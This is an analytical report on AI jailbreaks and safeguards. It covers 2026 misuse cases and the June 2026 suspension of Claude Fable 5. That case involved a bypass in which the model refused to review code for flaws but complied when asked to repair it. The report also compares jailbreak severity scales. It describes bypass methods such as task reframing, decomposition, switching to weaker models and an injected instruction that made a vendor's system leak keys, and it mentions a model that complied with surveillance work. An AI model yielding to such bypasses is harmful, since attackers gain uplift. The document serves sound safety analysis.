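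An attacker who needs only one zero-day exploit may still have to send many requests to get it. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had Claude search the software of network equipment around the clock, making thousands of calls to a reverse-engineering tool. One such workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. A monitor that reads whole sessions would have had plenty of evidence of this activity.

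Attackers search for a reusable bypass when they need the same thing millions of times. Anthropic hides most of Claude's reasoning so that competitors can't train their own models on it. One AI lab sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the reasoning. Most failed, and the lab then used the techniques that worked in a much larger operation. This wasn't a universal jailbreak in the usual sense, because the lab was after a trade secret rather than dangerous help, but it had the same incentive to find a technique it could reuse across many requests.

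The people in Anthropic's 2026 cyber cases had less reason to make such a search because they used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which had lighter safeguards. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. The cases therefore show how attackers deal with lighter safeguards, but little about what they would do against Fable 5's classifiers.

### Biology cases without a jailbreak

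The universality argument was first made about biological weapons, where public cases are scarce. Anthropic described five in its 2026 report and believes that no private company had published such evidence before. All five involve working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The request came through a platform that let dozens of life scientists use Claude from countries that Anthropic doesn't serve. The platform's developer sent blocked prompts to other companies' more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. In a jailbreak test on Claude, the block would count as a success, although the researchers could still get help from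 other models.

A researcher working on how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, so the researcher used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are much weaker. Anthropic judged the uplift limited, mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. This case is the best real-world evidence that classifiers can reduce uplift even when they don't stop the person, though it rests on Anthropic's own estimate of the uplift.

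Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application on pox viruses in about an hour, including the hypothesis and the experimental design. The classifiers let it through because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. More than a dozen unrelated customers shared the account that sent the request, and it exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few days. Sun and colleagues had imagined the reverse, with one attacker hiding behind several accounts. Account sharing also makes a user's history hard to interpret.

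The last two researchers redesigned toxins, and the classifier hardly interfered. Anthropic says this was by design, because it built the classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, not to restrict experts working on new compounds. It concluded that a classifier can't reliably tell what an expert intends, and that the most advanced biological abilities can be offered safely only to vetted users. A count of jailbreaks, universal or narrow, would miss these cases because the researchers rarely asked for anything that Claude refused.

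### Press claims about criminals and terrorists

In an essay for AI Frontiers, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that the terrorist group Boko Haram reportedly trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks.

The claim about Boko Haram comes from Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher who conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members in northeast Nigeria (HSToday, *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*). The former members described jailbreaking, deceptive prompting and the use of multiple accounts (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Juelich writes that users "have successfully circumvented some safeguards" (quoted in ADF Magazine). The Islamic State has reportedly offered jailbreak training since 2023 and has trained Boko Haram commanders (The Decoder, *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*).

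The essay therefore reports the training accurately, but the interviews can't establish how broad the techniques were or how many requests they took. One former member told Juelich that he would simply ask how to build a bomb and get a detailed answer. If that is right, the model had no effective safeguard for that question, and he needed no jailbreak. Former fighters also reported uplift. According to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), one told her that trial and error can kill and that AI provides accuracy. Nobody can check the answers they received, and the uses they described were conventional, such as planning attacks, repairing weapons and designing explosive devices. Some said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons, which is alarming but doesn't show that a chatbot has helped anyone make them.

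The claim about Russian criminals is harder to match to a case. The Russian-speaking developer whom OpenAI banned used decomposition, getting around refusals by asking for permitted pieces of the work. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking extortion group that planted instructions in an AI vendor's test system and made it reveal its keys. That was an attack on the vendor's software, not a jailbreak in the sense used for safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave may have had another case in mind, but these two don't support the claim as they worded it.

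### Which cases become public

Developers can publish only the misuse they detect, and they detect some kinds more easily than others. A monitor with an independent 0.1% chance of flagging each request would catch a campaign of 3,000 requests about 95% of the time and a campaign of 30 requests about 3% of the time. If the two sizes were equally common, large campaigns would outnumber small ones by about 32 to 1 among the detected cases. GTG-1002's thousands of requests are therefore weak evidence that serious misuse needs that many.

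The lack of universal jailbreaks in the reports is also weak evidence that people don't use them. A technique that evades every classifier triggers fewer alerts, so its user may be harder to find than someone whose requests are sometimes refused. Juelich learned about Boko Haram's methods from interviews, not from a developer's monitoring. People who run an open model on their own computers don't appear in any company's logs.

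Companies then choose what to publish. Anthropic says its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it found. A company has reasons to prefer stories in which it stopped the attacker, although Anthropic also published some failures, including a Chinese surveillance operation in which Claude complied over many sessions without intervention. The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that nobody can verify such claims. Outsiders have confirmed parts of some cases. In July 2026, for example, Microsoft described a method that a Russian espionage group used to spy on hotel guests, and Anthropic found the same method in the work of a group it had banned. But only the developer can see how an attacker got past a model's safeguards, and the dispute over universality depends on that information.

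Most public cases of misuse involve hacking, fraud, propaganda or surveillance. The eight case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), for instance, cover scams, the targeting of individuals and covert influence campaigns. Anthropic's five biology cases involve trained researchers backed by laboratories or institutions. None of these researchers resembles the novice in Anthropic's original threat model. The premise that such a novice can't succeed without a universal jailbreak still depends on expert judgement and small trials.

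## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 because of a jailbreak, the first time it had done so with any AI model. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow, and the dispute was about whether a jailbreak's breadth was the right thing to measure.

### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. A source close to the company says in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic told the government about the release several times beforehand and that the government did not object.

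The administration and Anthropic already distrusted each other. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that the administration had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company tried to bar the Pentagon from using its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. It also cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials were uneasy about the growing list of organisations with access to Mythos, which included a South Korean telecommunications firm they suspected of ties to China.

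That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

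Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and didn't explain the threat. At 5:21 pm Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive requiring government approval before the company could offer either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone at about 10 pm.

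Talks in Washington had reached an impasse by the following Tuesday. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after withdrawing it.

### What Amazon's researchers showed

Amazon does not appear to have published its report. The public knows its contents mainly through Anthropic and Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon. Anthropic sent her the report and asked for her opinion. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read the report.

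By her account, the researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when the researchers asked it to repair the code. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test whether the repairs work.

On 12 June Anthropic wrote that it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". On 30 June it added that in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. This code may be one of the test scripts that Moussouris describes, because a common way to check a repair is to attack the old flaw and see whether the attack still works. But an intruder can use such a script against any system that nobody has repaired yet, and Anthropic's first account left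 out this result, the one most likely to alarm an official.

Anthropic then checked whether other models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 were among those that could identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested (at least eight), including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

### Anthropic's case against a recall

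On 12 June Anthropic argued that a narrow potential jailbreak should not be a reason to recall a product that hundreds of millions of people use. It wrote that applying that standard to the whole industry would essentially stop new releases. The company also supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, as long as a law set out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

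Whether releases would stop depends on which models the standard covers. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos set. Models at or above that level would have to go through the administration. On this account, the standard would not affect most releases, but it would be very hard to meet for models above the bar, since UK AISI has found a jailbreak in every model it has tested.

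The official's reply also weakens the case for the directive. If models below the bar aren't threats, and those models produced everything in Amazon's report, then the report did not show anyone getting dangerous abilities out of Fable 5. To defend the directive on these terms, officials would need evidence that the technique could also unlock abilities that only a Mythos-class model has.

### The administration's case for acting

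David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his AI czar, gave the fullest public statement from the government's side in a post on X on 13 June. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises it. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had jailbroken the guardrails separating the consumer model from the full cyber abilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. The government then imposed the controls "reluctantly", he said, and wanted to lift them once Anthropic patched the jailbreak. He rejected the company's view that the problem wasn't serious, because Anthropic itself had lobbied for regulators to treat Mythos as a cyberweapon.

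The officials' complaint was mostly about how Anthropic responded, and it did not depend on how many requests the technique worked on. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the suspension "would have never happened" if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. This is a reasonable argument for caution. On 11 June nobody outside Amazon and Anthropic had assessed the technique, and a pause of a few days would do much less harm than a serious attack on a bank or hospital. Anthropic's own warnings had also made officials more likely to fear serious harm. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* notes that in 2023 Amodei said a jailbreak "could be life or death" if it got past protections in areas such as biology.

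The deadline weakens this argument. Deploying a new classifier can take Anthropic days, so if its source is right about the 90 minutes, the company probably couldn't have repaired the system in time and could comply with "fix or remove" only by removing it. Some officials may also have wanted more than a fix to one technique. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that the government insisted on guardrails nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible at present.

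The export control was also a strange response to a jailbreak because it restricted access by nationality. Under its terms, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while Anthropic's foreign engineers could not. It better fits a concern about foreign access. Tom's Hardware relays a Semafor report that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak. If the suspicion played a part, the directive is weaker evidence of what the government thinks of narrow jailbreaks. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

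### The security experts

Most of the security specialists who spoke publicly sided with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter dated 14 June asking the government to lift the controls. SC Media reports that he and others addressed it to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 people had signed within days. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research".

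The letter is good evidence of what defenders value but weak evidence about the jailbreak, because Moussouris wrote that her fellow signatories hadn't yet read Amazon's report. Two of its claims are also in tension. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* quotes the signatories as writing that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders". But according to The Decoder, they also argued that Anthropic's models are not uniquely good at finding flaws, and defenders lose less from the suspension if other models can do similar work. Both claims can be partly true if Fable 5 is much better than other models at hard tasks but no better at the easy ones in Amazon's report.

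The cryptographer Bruce Schneier was among the signatories, according to Fortune (2026). Schneier (2026) also wrote, in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". Readers' comments under the post suggest that he was referring to a separate claim by Pliny the Liberator, the hacker whose jailbreak Anthropic had disputed soon after the launch. The two positions are compatible, since Schneier could think that a safeguard failed and still oppose withdrawing the model.

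### Was it a jailbreak?

By the usual definition, Fable 5 was jailbroken, because it refused one request about a piece of code and then complied with another that served much the same purpose.

Moussouris disagrees, arguing that nobody bypassed the safeguards because finding a flaw, fixing it and testing the fix is the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defenders. Willison (2026) called the government's reading absurd, since coding models are meant to fix bugs and security flaws are the most important bugs to fix. Both argue that the answers were harmless, which is a separate question from whether the safeguards worked as designed. If a model refuses to list the flaws in a program but will repair them, anyone can find the flaws by comparing the old code with the new, so either the refusal was unnecessary or the repair revealed information the model should have withheld.

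IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026) reports that Amodei, on calls with officials, described Amazon's finding as a narrow bypass and not a full jailbreak. Anthropic's position had shifted by its redeployment post of 30 June, in which it used "bypass" and "jailbreak" as synonyms and classed all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then as minor.

A diagram in that post arranges requests from benign to ambiguous to harmful. The classifiers block ambiguous and harmful requests, along with those in the safety margin.

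| Category | What the technique unblocks | Anthropic's view of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | requests in the safety margin, sometimes ambiguous ones | very unlikely to be harmful |
| Narrow harmful | a specific harmful behaviour | typically low to moderate |
| Universal | a wide range of harmful behaviours | the most concerning |

Harm separates the first category from the second, and breadth separates the second from the third. A technique that worked on every request in the safety margin would therefore still be minor. On 12 June Anthropic had called Amazon's technique narrow, but under the later diagram it fell below the narrow harmful category.

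The technique is not clearly a minor one. Anthropic gives finding vulnerabilities as an example of an ambiguous request and building a chain of exploits as an example of a harmful one. Amazon's researchers got the model to find vulnerabilities and to write a single exploit, which falls somewhere between the two examples. Anthropic calls the technique minor mainly because weaker models could do the same work, so its classification depends more on uplift than on breadth.

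### Was it narrow?

Nobody has published a measurement of the technique's breadth on a fixed list of harmful cyber requests. Whether it was narrow also depends on what counts as one request. Amazon's researchers used the same approach on several pieces of code. If each program counts as a separate request, the technique may work on a great many. If "find the flaws in this code" counts as one kind of task, the technique covers only a small part of cyber misuse, which also includes writing ransomware and moving through a victim's network.

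Anthropic's system card uses the second way of counting, and by its definition the technique was narrow. No official has published evidence to the contrary. Sacks's description of a jailbroken barrier between Fable 5 and Mythos suggests something broader, but the sources who told Axios about Amazon's report said the researchers had reached "portions" of the Mythos model.

Even a technique limited to this one task could be enough for a skilled intruder if it worked on well-defended software with unknown flaws.

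### Did it give uplift?

Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is the strongest evidence in the case, and it favours the company. If Haiku 4.5 can write the same exploit demonstration, an attacker gains nothing by jailbreaking Fable 5 to get it. The manual steps also make the jailbreak less useful to a novice, who may not be able to carry them out.

However, the comparison covers only the results the researchers got, and the code they used was probably easy. Models may have read about catalogued flaws during training, and planted flaws are often simple to spot. A strong model and a weak one will both succeed on easy code, so the test can't show how far apart they would be on hard code. That gap can be very large, as it was between an unguarded Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Firefox test.

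Anthropic wrote in its redeployment post that Amazon's technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, but the tests it described there used the flaws from the original report. An informative experiment would apply the technique to code whose flaws Fable 5 can find and Opus 4.8 can't. If the classifiers let Fable 5 report those flaws, the technique was dangerous, whatever the original report contained. If they stopped it, Anthropic was right about the technique as well as the examples.

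### The repair and its cost

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which it says blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases. It says that in the remaining cases the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. In the post, Anthropic gave no sample size and no figure for variations on the technique. Variations matter more because a blocked attacker will try another wording.

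Opus 4.8, the fallback model, still answers the requests that the classifier blocks. In Anthropic's tests, it had found the same flaws and written the same exploit demonstration. Someone who repeated Amazon's experiment in July could probably have got similar results from it, so the new classifier can't have done much about the behaviour in the report. The classifier could make Fable 5 safer only where Fable 5 can do something that Opus 4.8 can't.

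Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more benign requests in routine coding and debugging, though it didn't say how many more. Moussouris had predicted this on the weekend of the suspension, writing that any attempt to remove the behaviour would only weaken the model for defence. She also thought nobody could meaningfully fix it, but the 99% figure suggests that Anthropic could at least block this version.

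According to Anthropic, researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic, which benefits from this judgement, reported it without test results. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the Commerce Department's own testers thought well of the safeguards that were in place when the department issued the directive.

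### Breadth as a public standard

When Fable 5 was suspended, Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak of the model. This did not change the government's mind, because officials wanted to know whether one particular technique was dangerous, and a narrower technique can be dangerous even if no universal jailbreak has been found. Outsiders also can't easily check such a claim, and Anthropic's statement left out UK AISI's jailbreak for single questions.

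Under a rule that only universal jailbreaks justify withdrawing a model, Fable 5 would have stayed on the market. On the published evidence that would have been the right result, but because other models could produce Amazon's examples, which made them harmless, and not because the jailbreak was narrow. If the same technique had uncovered an unknown flaw in software that thousands of hospitals use, and no other model could find it, the jailbreak would have been just as narrow and the model would still have stayed on the market under the rule.

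By the end of the month, the government had also dropped the opposite rule, that any jailbreak justifies withdrawal. It lifted the controls after Anthropic blocked one technique, although the company still said it expected people to find more. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, notify them of significant jailbreaks, and commit staff and computing power to joint research. Neither side has published the exact conditions for lifting the controls, so another developer can't tell what it would have to do in the same position.

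CNAS wrote on 26 June that the severity of the jailbreak was still contested, and it proposed a permanent process run by CAISI and the National Security Agency. The two would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce each one and its variants, test it on models from across the industry and decide what the public could safely see. Possible responses would include patching the jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more generally, limiting access to verified users and, as the strongest measure, cutting off public access. Such a process could have rerun Amazon's experiment in days. Anthropic meanwhile began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

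Without the report, outsiders can't check how many programs the researchers tested, how often the technique failed, how much skill the manual steps took or whether the exploit code worked. It is also unclear what the other companies told officials. CNAS wrote that officials had heard of jailbreaks by researchers at Amazon and several other companies, but Anthropic understood that the government had received only one. If another company found a different technique, Anthropic's tests on weaker models don't cover it.

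Security researchers routinely publish the details of a flaw once its maker has fixed it. Anthropic says the technique no longer works and exposed no capability that weaker models lack, so there is little reason to keep Amazon's report secret. Amazon could release the code samples and results without the prompts, and anyone could then run the samples through other models.

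## Scales that grade breadth instead of requiring it

After the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum each published a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. Breadth is only one of four factors in each scale, so a narrow jailbreak can get a high rating and a universal one can get the lowest.

Security teams already use a graded scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), to decide which software flaws to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes Anthropic's scale as explicitly modelled on CVSS.

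### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July 2026 and asked for criticism. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get a provisional level.

- **Capability gain** is uplift, meaning how far one successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, is for expert-level output, or a significant speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
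- **Breadth of capability gain** is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single software flaw scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to get from knowing the technique to a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, gets 0.

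Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at prompting language models. A jailbreak could therefore be very useful to expert hackers but score low on weaponization because only an expert prompter can make it work. Unreliable output lowers capability gain. If the model lists fifty possible flaws and only a specialist can tell which three are real, the attacker still needs the expertise that the model was supposed to replace.

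Anthropic describes the levels as exponential, each several times more serious than the one below. If the points on each axis work the same way, adding points multiplies the risk. For example, if each point tripled the risk, a jailbreak with 2 points for breadth and 1 for discoverability would be 3² × 3 = 27 times as risky as one with 0 on both. But a score of 0 only multiplies the risk by 1, so a jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new could still reach a high level by being broad, easy to use and public. Anthropic prevents this by stopping the scoring if the capability gain is 0 and rating the jailbreak CJS-0.

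The assessor may raise the provisional level but never lower it. Anthropic suggests three reasons to raise it. One output may be serious enough to need a response by itself, the developer may have no quick way to fix the jailbreak, or the jailbreak may combine with other open findings to create a materially worse risk.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's example ratings. A publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A basic attack on a website's database, of the kind common tutorials teach, is rated CJS-0.

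Anthropic gives two reasons for including breadth. A broad technique lets an attacker hit many targets or repeat an attack at scale, and it is more likely to cover every step of an attack that takes several. The second reason is a short version of the company's 2025 argument about biological weapons. In the new draft, that argument supports giving a jailbreak more points but no longer decides whether the jailbreak counts.

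### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum will test it on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until 21 December. Until then, the Forum advises against relying on it, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

This framework also covers only cyber jailbreaks. Each axis runs from 0 to 3, and Tom's Hardware describes the two ends as follows.

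| Axis | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | nothing beyond what existing models and tools can do | attacks comparable to those of a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | one specific action or target, with no way to adapt the technique | at least two unrelated kinds of cyber attack, without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | a highly skilled person has to steer the model | a novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
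| Ease of discovery | finding it takes heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope measure severity, and the other two axes measure likelihood. The Forum adds the scores from all four to get a final rating from low to critical. It treats capability gain as the most important axis, which sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. A jailbreak with no capability gain therefore can't earn a serious rating by being broad and public. Developers can handle a jailbreak that scores 0 through their ordinary policies and security ratings, but the Forum says the score doesn't mean they should ignore it.

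On the capability-gain axis, a score of 0 is defined relative to outside tools and a score of 3 relative to a model with no safeguards. A complete jailbreak of a weak model could fit both descriptions if the model adds little to public tools even when unguarded. A score of 0 would suit the Forum's purpose better, since an attacker would gain little.

A technique can get full marks for scope by working on only two unrelated kinds of attack, such as finding flaws and writing malware, whereas Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 reserved "universal" for techniques that unblock most or all cyber tasks. Counting kinds of attack can also undervalue a specialised technique. A jailbreak that gets a model to find flaws in any program but does nothing else would score below the full 3 for scope, though a skilled intruder might prefer it to one that gives modest help with two kinds of attack.

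Tom's Hardware calls Anthropic's draft "strikingly similar" to the Forum's framework. Anthropic co-founded the Forum, but nobody has confirmed that it helped write the framework.

### Scales without uplift

0DIN, the company that buys jailbreaks of many developers' models, had its own scoring formula before Anthropic published its draft. In 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly*, the company says that CVSS gave security researchers a common language for setting priorities and that jailbreaks need one too. The formula, as 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* sets it out, gives a score from 0 to 10:

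score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)

V is the share of AI companies whose models the technique works on, M is the share of models, and R is the share of subjects to which a user can redirect the technique. F is fidelity, the average amount of the prohibited content that the model provides. In 0DIN's example, a technique works on models from three of five companies and on seven of ten models overall, covers two of three subjects and has 80% fidelity, so it scores 6.95. If a user can't redirect it to any other subject, R is 0 and the score falls to 4.95.

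Different kinds of breadth account for 70% of the weight. More than half of that is breadth across companies and models, which the developers' definitions of a universal jailbreak leave out. Including it makes sense for a company that handles jailbreaks of many companies' models. However, the formula has no term for uplift, because fidelity measures how much prohibited content came out, not whether the attacker could have found it elsewhere. It also has no term for how dangerous the subject is, though the subjects that 0DIN scores range from chemical and biological threats to copyright violations (Thal, 2026, *JEF Framework Expansion*).

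CNAS (2026) also avoids a single cut-off by proposing three levels of universality. It rates depth and the quality of the answers separately, so a reader can see which property makes a jailbreak serious.

### Two invented findings

Two made-up cases show how the scales differ. In the first, a narrow finding, a team spends months getting a model to report one previously unknown, critical flaw in widely used server software. The technique works only on that program, an expert has to steer every step, and no other model or tool can find the flaw.

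In the broad finding, a prompt posted on a public forum gets the same model to comply with every kind of cyber request, and any beginner can paste it in. But the jailbreak damages the model's reasoning so badly that its answers add nothing to what free tools and other models already provide.

For 0DIN's formula, suppose both techniques work on one of ten models and one of five companies, fidelity is 100%, and kinds of cyber attack count as subjects. The Forum's totals are raw points, before it converts them to a rating.

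| Rule or scale | Narrow finding | Broad finding |
|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks only | doesn't count | counts as a failure |
| Anthropic's draft | 4 for capability gain, 0 for breadth and discoverability; the assessor can raise the level | CJS-0 |
| Frontier Model Forum | 3 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 3, with a high floor | 0 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, with a low ceiling |
| 0DIN | 3.65 | 6.65 |
| CNAS, universality only | lowest of three levels | middle level |

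The universal-only rule and Anthropic's draft lead to opposite conclusions. A developer that reported only universal jailbreaks would disclose the broad one, which helps nobody, and omit the narrow one, which could let a criminal break into thousands of servers.

The broad finding also scores higher on the Forum's raw points, 9 to 3. The order reverses only because capability gain has a special role, so that rule affects the result more than any of the descriptions on the other three axes.

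0DIN's formula, like the universal-only rule, favors the broad finding. If the broad finding worked on every model, it would score 10, while the narrow one could never score more than 7 because R would still be 0. This is a reasonable way to rank techniques by how many of 0DIN's customers they affect, but a poor way to judge how much danger they create.

Anthropic's draft handles the narrow finding less neatly than the table suggests. The finding gets nearly all of its points from capability gain, so its provisional level may be modest. The assessor can raise that level, and the draft's example of a reason to do so, a "novel and difficult-to-discover critical vulnerability in widely deployed software", fits the narrow finding exactly. But the assessor doesn't have to raise it, and two assessors could reasonably disagree about how far to raise it. The rating therefore depends largely on judgement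 when the attacker needs only one exploit, which is the case a universal-only rule handles worst.

The scales also distinguish between universal jailbreaks. Suppose a government institute finds one after weeks of expert work and reports it privately, while another is already circulating among users. A universal-only rule treats both as the same failure. Anthropic's draft gives the private one 0 for discoverability, which reflects that the developer has time to fix it. If the technique leaked, the developer would have to rate it again.

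### How the scales treat chains

Suppose a developer receives reports of three jailbreaks for one model. One gets the model to find a certain type of flaw, another gets it to write exploits for that type, and a third gets it to hide malicious code from antivirus software. None is universal, so under a rule that counted only universal jailbreaks, the developer would have nothing to report. Under Anthropic's draft, each might be rated low or medium alone, but the assessor can raise the level because the three together cover most of an attack.

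This provision covers only open findings, meaning those the developer knows about and hasn't fixed, so it misses narrow jailbreaks that an attacker has kept private. Someone also has to look for links between findings, and that work grows quickly as findings accumulate. Forty open findings make 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three.

The rule about zero capability gain could also lead assessors to underrate a chain of jailbreaks. If each jailbreak in the chain unblocks a step that some public tool could already perform, each has a capability gain of 0. Scoring then stops at CJS-0, and on a literal reading the assessor never considers the links between the jailbreaks. Yet a model that carries out all the steps in order might give a novice something no public tool offers. An assessor could avoid this by treating the chain as one finding and measuring its capability gain as a whole.

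Decomposition, which splits a task into smaller requests that the model permits, is harder to fit into these scales because it involves no bypass to report. Popular definitions of a jailbreak are looser, and Kumari's article includes breaking a request into smaller steps among the methods. If developers accepted decomposition as a finding, a scale based on uplift could rate it. It would score high for scope and discovery because it is public and works for many kinds of attack. Its capability gain would depend on how much the permitted answers helped, which researchers have begun to measure by giving those answers to weaker models.

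### A baseline that moves

Both new scales measure capability gain against the tools available at the time of the assessment. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, the same model behaviour drops from a severe rating to CJS-0 once every scanner can find the flaw. The Frontier Model Forum similarly notes in its report on cyber risks that a capability that is advanced today may become common defensive practice.

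Anthropic's baseline for Fable 5's classifiers also moves, because they are meant to stop the model from finding flaws that other widely available models can't. When a competitor's model catches up, a request can move from Anthropic's high-risk category to its low-risk one, which makes a jailbreak that unblocks it less severe.

For a decision about one jailbreak today, this is the right comparison. If an attacker can get the same help from another model, patching this one does little to stop the attack. The trouble comes when several developers make the same comparison. The capability gain from one jailbreak is

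gain = best result with the jailbreak − best result without it

Suppose public tools can complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and two companies' models can each complete 80% when jailbroken. An attacker who can't jailbreak the first model can use the second, so the first company's jailbreak has a gain of 80 − 80 = 0. The second company's jailbreak also has a gain of 0 for the same reason. Both companies can close their reports as informational, although fixing both jailbreaks would cut the share of tasks an attacker can complete from 80% to 10%.

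The result depends on whether the baseline includes other companies' models in their jailbroken state. Tom's Hardware's explanation of the Forum's framework suggests that the baseline includes models with weaker safeguards. In its example, a jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic gains the attacker little, because black-market services and less guarded language models already offer this. On that reading, one careless company can lower the severity rating of jailbreaks at all the others. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind the leaderboard, draws the opposite conclusion from the same situation, arguing that one company's safeguards aren't enough while another's still fail.

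A moving baseline also makes ratings hard to compare over time. Tom's Hardware points out that a 0 in 2026 probably won't mean the same as a 0 in 2028. If a developer's average rating fell over those two years, the cause might be better safeguards or better tools elsewhere. The floor in Anthropic's draft doesn't prevent this, because it only limits what an assessor can do within one assessment.

OpenAI and Anthropic already use fixed baselines to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. A fixed baseline would make no sense for Log4Shell, because its score would stay severe forever, but it would show how much help attackers can get now compared with a few years ago. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice of baseline an open question that might benefit from common industry practices. A developer could publish both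 scores, using the gain over current tools to decide how urgently to respond and the gain over the tools available on a fixed date to track the overall danger.

### Developers as their own assessors

Capability gain is the most important score on both scales, and it is hard for outsiders to check. The assessor needs the jailbreak, its outputs and the results of running the same task on other models. In most cases only the developer has all three.

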